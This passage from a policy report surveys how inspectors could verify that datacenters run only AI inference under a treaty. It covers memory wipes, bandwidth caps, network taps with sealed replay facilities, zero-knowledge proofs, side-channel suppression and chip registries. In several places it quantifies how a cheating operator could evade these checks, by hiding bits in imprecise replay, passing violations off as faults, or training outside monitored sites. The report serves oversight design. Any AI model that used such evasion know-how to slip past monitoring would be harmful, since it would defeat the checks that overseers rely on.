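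An operator could lie about having erased the memory, so inspectors need proof. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test that doesn't require them to trust the machine. The inspector sends a short random number, which the machine uses to calculate enough data to fill its entire memory. The inspector then asks for values from random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A machine that has kept something else in its memory is missing some of the values and has to recalculate them, which delays its replies.

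The method is secure if recalculation takes longer than the time allowed. Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond. The processor it tested can perform about 40,900 of the necessary calculations in that time, and the firm arranged the data so that recovering any missing value takes at least 65,536. However, filling 130 GiB with Amodo's first arrangement would have taken 61 hours, because it required calculating about 2,000 times as many values as the memory could hold. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made the process far faster.

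Amodo has demonstrated a complete wipe only on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory and all of an attached drive. For datacenter hardware, it measured calculation speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled them up to estimate that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray would take 43 minutes. The firm has corrected its estimates once, after leaving out part of the security requirement.

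Disks take much longer. Amodo took an hour and 35 minutes to fill a single 1 TB drive, which averaged about 160 MB/s rather than the advertised 4,000 MB/s. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would need over 24 hours. That figure is extrapolated from one drive, although people sometimes quote it as the result of a test on a whole rack. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the time considerably.

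People also disagree about how much data could survive a wipe. Some readers of Amodo Design's inventory of memory in a GB200 rack conclude that a wipe would miss more than 100 TB, mostly spare drive capacity that the computer can't normally address. Amodo expects to get the unwiped remainder below 1 GiB with a minimal operating system, but says this needs further work. It has not measured the remainder on a full rack. The difference matters because Clymer calculates that a wipe must cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to be sure of removing a hidden 1 GB model.

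Moving the drives out of the racks would solve both problems, and Amodo is exploring datacenter layouts that would allow this. Without drives, a daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of a rack's working time, plus the time to reload the model. An hourly wipe would leave only 17 minutes in each hour for customers. All the machines that can exchange data quickly also have to be wiped together, because an operator could otherwise move files between them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, lists memory wiping only as an additional defense, alongside physical monitoring and other checks, which seems right on present figures.

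### What permitted users would lose

People who only exchange text with a chatbot would notice little change under a bandwidth cap of 10 MB/s. Lucid Computing estimates that a fully loaded rack receives 5 to 6 MB/s of text, including the overhead of encryption and formatting, and sends 1 to 2 MB/s.

Images need more bandwidth. Lucid expects a rack that mostly analyzes images to take in 30 to 60 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's image generator stayed below 1 MB/s, but it ran on a tiny cluster. With the same traffic per chip, a rack of 72 chips would exceed 10 MB/s. Video generation seems manageable because it is slow. Systems that watch video, or that follow a computer screen to operate it, could be harder to accommodate because they take in images continuously. Regulators could allow more bandwidth for such services, but a cheater could use it too.

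Slow links between racks also make it hard to move a long conversation from one rack to another. While a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to start again with every new question. For a model with the dimensions of Covenant-72B, these take up about 330 KB per token at two bytes per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would produce 33 GB, which would take 55 minutes to move to another rack at 10 MB/s. The text itself is only about 400 KB and moves almost instantly, so when a conversation changes racks, the new rack has to read it again from the beginning. Lucid's random routers would cause this with every request, and the company says that the effect on performance needs more research.

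Some models are too large for one rack, or run more efficiently on several. To serve them, operators could connect small groups of racks with fast cables and apply the cap to each group's outside connections. But a group of four racks also has enough memory to train a model four times as large as one rack could. If the permitted group size grows along with commercial models, the cap becomes a weaker barrier to training with each increase.

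Loading a new 6 TB model through the capped connection would take a week at 10 MB/s, so some exception is unavoidable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing the weights through a server that the inspectors trust, which checks that the model is approved before sending it on at full speed. Operators would use this exception constantly if they had to reload every rack after each wipe.

Software developers would also have to reorganize their services. In Lucid's design, a rack may only answer requests. If a model wants to search the web or run a program, an outside machine has to do it and send back the result as a new request. Lucid thinks companies could manage this with modest changes, but it would be much more disruptive for researchers who debug models interactively, install software as they go or fine-tune a model on the same machines. Scientific users might be even worse off. Weather simulation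 also runs on AI chips, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test how a cap would affect it.

### Does reinforcement learning count as inference?

These limits all assume that training involves constant communication. This is true of pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but less true of reinforcement learning, which developers use afterwards to improve the model's reasoning and ability to carry out tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Only the adjustment is training in the strict sense, while the attempts are inference and take up a large part of the computing.

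Clymer argues that a developer could therefore use inspected datacenters for the attempts and a small amount of unmonitored compute for the adjustments. The developer would still have to get results out past the inspectors' checks and new weights back in under the cap. Clymer thinks current prototypes are loose enough to allow this, and that training might hardly slow down.

Nobody has tested the argument. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not include reinforcement learning in their experiments and say that interconnect limits may not work against it. Lucid excludes reinforcement learning from its estimate when the model fits in one rack. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning could make an existing model considerably more capable without a new pretraining run. A treaty can define all reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors can't use a bandwidth cap to distinguish a model's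 attempts at practice problems from its answers to customers. They would need to check what the racks compute, for instance by repeating a sample of the work.

### How long would a retrofit take?

Several proposals give a figure of one to two years, but for different things. In Astral Codex Ten, it is the time until Plan A's monitoring technology is ready. In the notes to a version of MIRI's draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it is the time needed to add security features to existing chips if governments already know where the chips are. That work could start only after two to five years of research into features that a capable state can't defeat, so the whole process would take three to seven years. Waiting for new chips with built-in features would be slower, since the notes cite an estimate of four years for that stage alone.

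Network limits are faster to set up because they don't require changes to the chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a company could install simple software monitors in a couple of person-weeks, which might suit a voluntary scheme within one country. Clymer expects secure bandwidth limiters to be feasible with a year's lead time, but thinks memory wipes may be impractical on that schedule.

Clymer is also the most explicit about how strong the measures must be. To be confident that they would substantially slow training with today's algorithms, Clymer wants at least one of three things: memory wipes every few minutes, an accounting of more than 95% of a datacenter's computation or memory, or repeated calculations so exact that less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic could hide something else. Clymer knew of no demonstration that had reached any of these levels at the time of writing.

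Results published since then support the same conclusion. Amodo's wipe takes 43 minutes, about ten times too long, even without disks. Power meters come closer to the second target but still miss it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that even under the most favorable restrictions, power readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 5.9% of a machine's declared capacity.

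In a later note, Clymer was more hopeful, predicting that researchers would probably prototype some of the stronger measures within months. Clymer thought memory accounting and repeated calculation were the most likely to work. Clymer estimates that strong measures, if installed early enough, would delay a determined developer by at least a year, and governments could use that time to develop more robust security features for the chips themselves. The estimate assumes that people are looking for ways around the limits. If AI systems were already inventing new training methods quickly, Clymer sees no fundamental reason why the limits would hold.

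## How could inspectors confirm that a datacenter runs only inference?

Inspectors have to check what the chips are computing to rule out reinforcement learning and unapproved models, but neither side can trust the other's machines. A bandwidth cap doesn't reveal which computations are running.

The operator's servers hold model weights, unpublished methods and customers' conversations, which inspectors could steal if they had full access. The inspectors also can't rely on the operator's chips, because the operator may have altered them to give false reports. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI plans for the worst case, in which each side is a government working with all its companies and has some of the best hackers in the world.

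A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but it may be impossible to build. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly undetectable even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to make electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Recent proposals therefore let each side bring its own machines and have the machines check each other's results.

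Inspectors have one advantage because a cheating operator wants to stay hidden. They need to detect only one attempt to cheat, whereas someone defending an ordinary computer network must stop every attack. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. Imperfect checks can therefore be enough, especially if inspectors use several kinds.

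### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification. The first uses security features inside AI chips. The second uses network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data on a cable, and the third uses sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

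Many chips already have some of the features needed for the first layer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it is running. It is fast, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that the user has to trust the manufacturer. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not given an American operator the secret keys for forging such statements. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the technology promising for protecting privacy but is unsure whether governments could accept its security assumptions.

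Sensors are easier to add to an existing building, but they provide weaker evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of synchronized training in a site's power use. The researchers tested it on synthetic data because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. The detector would also flag small training jobs that a treaty allowed. In an informal experiment, someone made the power use of a real training run follow an arbitrary curve, which suggests that an operator could hide the rhythm. Power readings are therefore useful mainly as a supplement, for instance to check whether a site's declared work accounts for its electricity use.

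Network taps suit existing datacenters best because inspectors can add them without replacing any chips. However, taps cover only datacenters that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

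### From the cable to the verdict

In Cankaya's design, inspectors first divide the datacenter into units of perhaps a few hundred chips, each connected to everything outside it by only a few cables. They fit each cable with a tap that calculates a hash of each batch of data passing through. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Nobody can work out the data from the hash, and changing one letter of the data produces a different hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

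The hashes commit the operator to a record. If the inspectors later ask for the data behind a hash, the operator can't substitute more innocent-looking data, because it wouldn't match the hash. The inspectors can therefore choose what to check after the work is finished. An operator who can't predict what they will choose has to keep the whole record accurate.

The operator also needs to know that the tap sends out nothing except hashes. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, gives both sides the same signal, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the tap's. Both sides can examine the splitter under a microscope because it contains no electronics. The operator's own equipment then passes the hashes on at times the tap can't control, so their timing can't carry a hidden message. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm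 that the hashes haven't changed.

To check a sample, the inspectors send randomly chosen hashes over a one-way link into a sealed facility inside the datacenter. The facility contains at least three small clusters: one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. The operator supplies the data behind the hashes and the details needed to repeat the computation. Each cluster checks that the data match the hashes, runs the declared model on the recorded input, compares the result with the recorded output and then applies the treaty's rules. A verdict leaves the facility only if the clusters agree, and it is normally just a list of the hashes they checked.

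If data are missing or don't match their hash, the operator fails the check. If the replay gives a different output, investigators must find out whether a fault or a false declaration caused it. If the clusters disagree with each other, no verdict is released. A malicious machine could cause disagreements on purpose to leak one bit of information each time, so the two sides would need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

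Replay requires fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to vet completely. Cankaya proposes controlling them with a small, simple device. The device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the output the operator recorded. Without that output, a compromised chip can't fake a match, so it has to do the calculation.

Arms control offers some precedent for the sealed facility. CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads, analyzes radiation measurements on simple hardware and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no result. A language model is far more complicated than a radiation detector, so the precedent supports the idea of restricting what inspectors learn more than it shows that anyone can build such a facility for AI.

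### Why results have to be reproducible

Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software, how the operator has divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips process together. A tiny difference can change the next word a model produces, and therefore the rest of its output.

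Under these conditions, many honest operators would fail an inspection that required exact matches, but accepting near matches would let a cheater hide information in the choice of words. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a cheater could still hide about 0.1 bits per token even if inspectors used a good existing method of comparison. In a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days.

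By the same estimate, a cheater who faked hardware failures could send only about one kilobit a day, so imprecise replay is by far the larger problem. A tenth of a bit is about 0.5% of what a token could carry in theory, roughly fifty times the 0.01% limit in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*

The solution is to repeat the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya argues that only the number of requests in each batch changes from moment to moment, so an operator who logs it, along with the fixed details of the hardware, software and weights, gives inspectors enough to reproduce the result. Cankaya has demonstrated the necessary emulation for a model with four billion weights. Cankaya and colleagues also note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a frontier model's calculations reproducible, supposedly with minimal loss of speed. Exact replay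 also lets an operator regenerate old outputs when inspectors ask for them instead of storing them all.

The engineering may be a bigger burden than the lost speed. Critics of exact replay point out that every component has to behave identically, including software that vendors keep secret, and that any update can break the match. Lucid Computing, which is developing a rival approach, adds that developers would have to redesign their models and surrounding software to remove randomness and tasks that finish in an unpredictable order. These objections are strongest for laboratories that change their code every day. Exact replay would be easier at an inference-only site, which could run a few approved models on software that rarely changes.

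Servers also send data that doesn't come from a model, such as error logs, temperatures and fan speeds. No replay can reproduce this data, so the treaty would have to limit how much of it leaves the site. Otherwise, a cheater could hide other data in it.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the sealed facility has 1% of the site's computing power. Because it has to imitate the operator's chips on different hardware, each replay takes ten times as much computing as the original. The facility can then check one computation in 1,000, and an operator who makes false declarations should expect to make about 1,000 before inspectors find one.

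If the inspectors choose at random, the chance that they find at least one of k false computations is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵏ.

| False computations | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If inspectors always check the same share of computations, the chance of catching a false one depends on how many there are, not on the size of the site, so a cheater gains nothing by hiding them among billions of honest ones. A fixed number of checks gives weaker protection as a site grows. By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 checks without a mismatch give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the record is false. In a record of a billion computations, up to a million could still be false.

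Whether 1,000 false computations matter depends on how large each one can be. Lucid Computing's guess about Claude Fable implies that processing one token takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A 10,000-token exchange then takes 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 1,000 of them take 8 × 10¹⁸, which is 1/125,000 of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty bans a training run. An operator would need 125 million false computations of this size to reach that threshold, and inspectors should expect to check about 125,000 of them. The treaty therefore has to limit the size of each entry, because an operator who could declare a week of work as a single computation could conceal a whole training run with one false entry.

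Mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, while a cheater could pass off violations as faults. Suppose one honest computation in a million goes wrong at a site that runs a billion a day. With one in 1,000 checked, inspectors would see about one false alarm a day. If they acted only after ten unexplained mismatches, a cheater could expect to get through about 10,000 false computations. That is far too few for a large training run, but it may be enough for smaller violations, such as briefly running a forbidden model.

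Taps record only what enters and leaves a unit, so more sampling can't reveal what happens inside it. An operator could run an undeclared computation in spare time, and the taps would record nothing until the results left the unit. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents an operator from getting results out undetected but doesn't directly prevent the computation. The proposals therefore combine replay with other measures, such as the bandwidth caps and memory wipes described above.

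### Whose hardware should repeat the work?

If replay takes place on hardware that the inspectors trust, that hardware can examine the program and the weights. The simplest rule is a list of approved models and inference programs. The hardware checks each sampled computation against the list, so nobody has to judge whether an unfamiliar program is training in disguise. Without a list, that judgment could be difficult, because Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any procedure that correctly classifies the behavior of every possible program. Inspectors would have to restrict how developers write their programs or accept some false alarms.

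An approved list would also hinder reinforcement learning, which bandwidth caps do not fully prevent. An operator could still collect practice attempts from an approved model and train on them elsewhere, but the datacenter could not run the improved model because its weights would not be on the list. The operator would have to keep collecting attempts from the old version, which is probably much less effective for training. Inspectors would need to examine what the prompts were about to stop this as well.

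The disadvantage is that the inspectors' hardware handles the operator's secrets and could leak them. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a training method would take only 80 seconds. Cankaya therefore accepts practically no leakage from the sealed facility, because he thinks even a few bits could matter. Such strict protection is more realistic for the facility than for a whole datacenter, because the facility may occupy as few as three racks.

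If the operator's own hardware does the replay, the inspectors' machines never handle the secrets, but the inspectors can't tell which program ran. They can check only what is visible from outside, such as the size of the input and output and the amount of computing in between. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test based on such facts.

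A workload is compartmentalized if it splits into pieces that each have a small input, a small output and limited computing. Inference has this property because an answer depends only on a fixed model and a conversation, and even a million-token conversation takes only about 2 MB. In training, each step depends on all the steps before it, so reproducing the result of training on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much input and computing as reproducing a million-token conversation.

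A cheater would have difficulty dividing training into steps small enough to look like conversations, because each step has to start from the current state of the training. For a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3, that state takes up roughly 10 to 20 TB, which is millions of times larger than a conversation. Known compression methods achieve far smaller reductions. The one used for Covenant-72B, for example, shrank updates by a factor of 146.

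Reuter and colleagues argue that no datacenter could pass their test during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to defeat it. Their argument is theoretical, and attempts to break the protocol will better show how strong it is. The test also assumes a fixed model. If an operator could regularly load new weights trained at a hidden site, the datacenter could contribute to reinforcement learning and still pass, because each version would count as fixed. The proposal therefore looks better suited to ruling out large training runs inside a datacenter than to confirming that it runs only approved models.

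### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation was correct, and it doesn't reveal the computation's secret inputs. An operator could use one to show that an answer came from a model whose weights have a particular hash, without revealing the weights. Inspectors could check the proof on their own computers, which would not need to handle secret data. Cankaya treats such proofs as a second plan, to replace the sealed facility if they become practical.

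Cryptographic proofs of inference are currently very slow to produce. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At half its peak speed, the chip could do the ordinary calculation in about a third of a second, so the proof took roughly 2,400 times as long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also puts the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights.

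A more exact proof takes longer to produce. zkLLM works with whole numbers, which give slightly different results from the rounded decimals that AI chips use, and a cheater could exploit the difference. In an informal experiment with tiny models, a proof that reproduced the chip's exact rounding took over a million times as long as the original calculation. A whole-number version was about ten times faster than that proof, but a cheater could still hide roughly 0.3 bits of information per token.

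Inspectors don't need a proof of every token, although experts usually conclude from such figures that the method takes too much computing power. If each proof requires a million times as much computation as the original work, a site that sets aside 0.1% of its computing power can prove one token in a billion. The inspectors choose the tokens after the operator has committed to the record. A cheater could expect to produce about a billion false tokens, or a few gigabytes of hidden data, before being detected.

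The idea is less attractive for two reasons. Each token depends on the whole conversation before it, so a proof might have to cover 10,000 tokens to check one, which would take about 10,000 times as much computation. An operator could avoid this by committing to the model's stored intermediate results and proving only the latest step. But a cheater could falsify those results too, and they are much larger than a word, perhaps 30 KB per token, so the hidden data would then come to about 30 TB.

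Whether 30 TB is acceptable depends on the size of the illicit run. That much data could include about 1,100 of the 27 GB compressed updates from the earlier example. At a site with 1,400 racks, that is less than one update per rack, so a large run could barely begin. A run on twenty racks is more worrying because they could exchange updates 55 times, though that is probably too few for a full training run. Sampling therefore makes million-fold proofs more useful than their reputation suggests, but they would still need a bandwidth cap.

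Errors in the proof software are another risk. Programmers have sometimes left out a necessary condition, which let people prove false statements without anyone noticing. Standard systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which a company may consider a trade secret. Researchers have found a way to hide it for simpler networks that process images.

The amount of computation needed for proofs may fall quickly. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that there is no fundamental barrier to practical proofs, even for frontier training. Anchuri and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, in which the operator commits to every intermediate value but reveals only a few along randomly chosen paths. This gives statistical evidence instead of a complete proof, which may be enough for inspectors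 who already rely on samples.

### What exists and what is still on paper

The parts of this system are at very different stages of development. Network taps are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, and telecommunications companies use taps for legal wiretaps. In both cases, though, the owner trusts the equipment.

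Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap, the Secure Gateway Device, for owners and inspectors who distrust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes a "digital perimeter", in which inspectors obtain a commitment to all the traffic that enters or leaves a cluster, and the device builds on this idea. The device calculates hashes and also removes places where someone could hide a message. For example, network packets contain numbers that have to be unpredictable, and whoever chose them could use them to encode a message. To prevent this, the operator and the inspector each commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

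The device exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 Mbit/s. A typical connection at the edge of a datacenter carries 100 Gbit/s, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have reached that speed with a modified network switch that removes hidden messages from traffic, so the target looks realistic. The designers expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version with the cleaning functions wired into a purpose-made chip, which nobody has built yet.

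Amodo Design is investigating whether simple optical splitters can tap the fastest cables inside a datacenter. Inspectors would need to tap those cables to check permitted training, but not at an inference-only site, where the fast cables between racks have been removed.

Taps are useful only if data can't leave by another route, such as radio signals or power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes metal enclosures, jamming, sensors and unannounced inspections to reduce hidden communication to a few kilobits per second. Blocking it completely would be far more expensive. At five kilobits per second, sending out a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years.

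MIRI estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price, not counting guards or inspectors. The estimate comes from a three-week survey of published research, and no one has tested the combined defenses against a skilled attacker. Nobody has yet demonstrated the full process, from the tap to a verdict on whether the datacenter runs only inference, even at the small scale at which Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested bandwidth monitoring.

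### Trade secrets and private conversations

Companies may object that a system designed to record everything is dangerous no matter how well it works. Lucid Computing considers this the most serious drawback of replay, because auditors and laboratories would have to agree on a facility that both trust with model weights and users' data. If the facility leaked this information, the operator could not undo the damage.

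Cankaya's design addresses part of the objection. No confidential data leave the site, even in encrypted form, and inspectors see only verdicts in a format both sides have agreed on. Short verdicts also limit what a dishonest inspector could learn. If each of 3,000 audits returned one of four answers, together they could reveal at most 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. An inspector might still extract something valuable by choosing the samples carefully, so the selection has to be truly random.

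Storage is a harder problem for users' privacy. The operator has to keep the data behind every hash, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the treaty requires. It can regenerate outputs, but it has to store users' questions. A company that deleted a customer's conversation on request would fail any later challenge about it, because a missing record counts as a failure. Companies would therefore have to hold private conversations that they might otherwise have erased, which would make them more attractive targets for thieves and for their own governments. A short retention period would reduce the danger but give inspectors less time to re-examine old records with better software.

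A machine that confirms a site runs only approved models has to repeat calculations but doesn't need to interpret what people wrote. Cankaya wants a system that could also detect forbidden uses by having AI programs read the sampled conversations. A government could extend such a system from detecting dangerous uses to detecting political ones. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Negotiators could go further and allow the sealed facility to run only software that identifies which model ran.

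Trade secrets would matter less under Plan A, since companies would have to publish much of their research anyway. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would have to protect methods that the drafters consider too dangerous to spread. The risk to users is the same under both plans.

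## What can reporting by small clusters achieve?

A duty to report would let a government know who owns small clusters and where they are. Reports can't show what the chips are computing, so their value depends on how well officials can check them and how often officials find owners who don't report.

### Why small sites are poor candidates for a retrofit

An inference-only retrofit would barely affect a cluster of 16 chips, because the chips fit into one rack and could keep training over the rack's internal links. The sealed facility that Cankaya proposes for replay inspections might fill three racks, making it larger than the cluster it would check.

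There are also many small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates that 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide have enough power for about 10,000 H100s, while 10,000 to 30,000 have enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these sites contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which. A cluster of 16 H100s draws too little power to appear in either count.

A retrofit would also prevent work that even the strictest proposal, MIRI's draft treaty, allows. University groups use small clusters largely to train and adjust small models, and the draft treaty lets anyone do this without approval using up to 10²² FLOP.

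### What an owner would file

A useful report could be as short as an entry in the MIRI draft's register, which gives a cluster's location, chips and network links. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry that also records the owner and is updated with every sale, and they think a country could set one up in under a year. A reporting tier could add one line on the cluster's general purpose, such as medical imaging or running a chatbot.

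A hospital with three eight-chip H100 servers would give its name and address, list 24 serial numbers, describe the network and give its use of the chips as "analysis of scans". Its next report would be the same unless it bought, sold or moved hardware.

The cluster's owner would normally file the report. If a firm keeps its servers in someone else's datacenter, the datacenter's operator could also file one, and officials could compare the two. A university would need a single office to report for all its departments, because two research groups may each own a server without knowing about the other's.

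The line on how a cluster is used is the weakest part of the report, since officials have no other record to check it against. It could still help them decide whom to visit. It might also make prosecution easier, because a false statement on a form may be simpler to prove than an illegal training run.

### Checking reports against sales

Manufacturers would have to report too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that chip makers and their suppliers give an international body their production volumes, technical specifications and sales records, with regular and surprise audits. Officials could then compare the serial numbers in sales records with those in owners' reports. A chip is missing if it was sold but no owner reports it and nobody has certified its destruction.

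For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If one of them keeps poor records or sells to a front company, investigators may lose track of the chip. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer.

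Honest mistakes would limit the method further. If a registry covered a million chips and clerks got 1% of the entries wrong, officials would have 10,000 mismatches to explain. They could easily overlook a missing cluster of 16 chips, though they would be much more likely to notice 50,000 missing chips.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used public research, without legal powers, to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of datacenters accounts for only 15% of the chips. The catalog covers only the largest sites, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Still, it appears easier to learn who bought a chip than which building it is in, and a registry would record the address. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

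### Reporting compared with moving the chips

MIRI's draft would go much further and move small clusters into monitored facilities, where their owners would use them remotely. Governments would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1 and those above 1,000 by day 10. By day 100, they would have found every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents and would be moving the smaller ones.

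Moving the chips gives governments far more control than requiring reports does. Inspectors can see the machines, check what they are running and switch them off. If a country abandons the agreement, other countries know where its chips are and have fewer places to disable. Under a reporting rule, an owner could file an accurate report and then combine the cluster with others the next day.

Owners would pay for that control in different ways:

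- **Universities** probably have most of the information for a report in their equipment records already. If they had to move their clusters, most experiments could continue over a remote connection, but students and researchers who work on the hardware itself would lose access to it.
- **Hospitals** would have to send patient data to an outside facility, or stop using AI chips for work that has to stay on their premises. A report would require only details of the hardware. Wherever the chips are, the draft requires a hospital that wants to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP to give the treaty's staff supervised access to all its training data. The treaty body could make exceptions for medical technology.
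- **Laboratories with fast instruments**, such as microscopes that produce large amounts of data, would need a fast connection to the new site. Some experiments use the results immediately to adjust the instrument, and a delay could make them impractical.
- **Small firms** that already rent computing would notice little. Those that bought servers to save money would face downtime during the move and possibly rent afterwards. They also couldn't resell parts from broken chips without permission.

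Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce these burdens by buying the chips or by subsidizing electricity at the monitored sites. They note that the US government could take private property for public purposes if it paid appropriate compensation. If small clusters held 1% of the world's stock of chips, a figure used here only for illustration, buying them all at mid-2025 prices would cost about $6 billion. Finding that money would probably be easier than persuading thousands of institutions to give up machines they use every day.

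A government could also start by requiring reports, and move clusters only if too many owners failed to file or gave false information. Scher and colleagues consider a similar staged approach, but warn that it could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

### How far decentralized training has got

Rahman finds that many small clusters can together train models above the compute thresholds in current laws. How much this matters depends on how large such training runs have become.

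Rahman cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest published run, used about 0.7% of that. The largest models of 2026 have probably used more compute than GPT-5, which would fit Scott Alexander's lower figure of about 0.1%.

Rahman expects runs with roughly a hundred times Covenant's compute to be feasible in practice, which would bring them close to GPT-5. This estimate concerns what current methods allow, not when anyone will attempt such a run. The largest runs would also need tens of trillions of tokens of training text, more than developers have gathered from the open web.

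Decentralized training is far from producing a frontier model, but its scale is already within a factor of about two of what MIRI's draft would forbid.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry combined with location verification is the most promising of several measures Rahman assesses for making small clusters easier to oversee. Decentralized training is inefficient, so it needs more chips than the same run in one datacenter, and a registry that covers most chips makes it harder to collect them unnoticed.

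In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes ten milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is distant, because network traffic may have delayed the reply.

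The CAIS Action Fund, which supports a bill to require location checks, puts their accuracy at about 50 miles. The checks are therefore better at detecting exports than at detecting small clusters that merge. They can show that a chip sold to a firm in Texas has left the state, but not that somebody has moved ten registered clusters into one warehouse across town.

People disagree about whether the checks work on chips already sold. The CAIS Action Fund says they need only a software update, and Nvidia says its chips can already gather the necessary data, according to Transformer. Rahman says many older chips lack the firmware (built-in software) that an update would require. These claims can all be true, since an update might work on recent Nvidia chips but not on older ones or those of other makers. Scher and colleagues add that owners could decline the update, although manufacturers could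 bundle it with essential security fixes.

More powerful controls would mostly require new hardware. For example, a chip could require a temporary license and stop working if the authorities didn't renew it. Until such chips replaced the existing stock, owners of older ones would be unaffected.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that the software for location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, projects a feasible but "non-trivial" cost for a full system. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious results,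 and they think supporters of pings have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

CSET also recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales. That would help a registry of small clusters too. If only owners were responsible for reporting missing chips, one who stopped filing might go unnoticed.

### Whistleblowers, inspections and money

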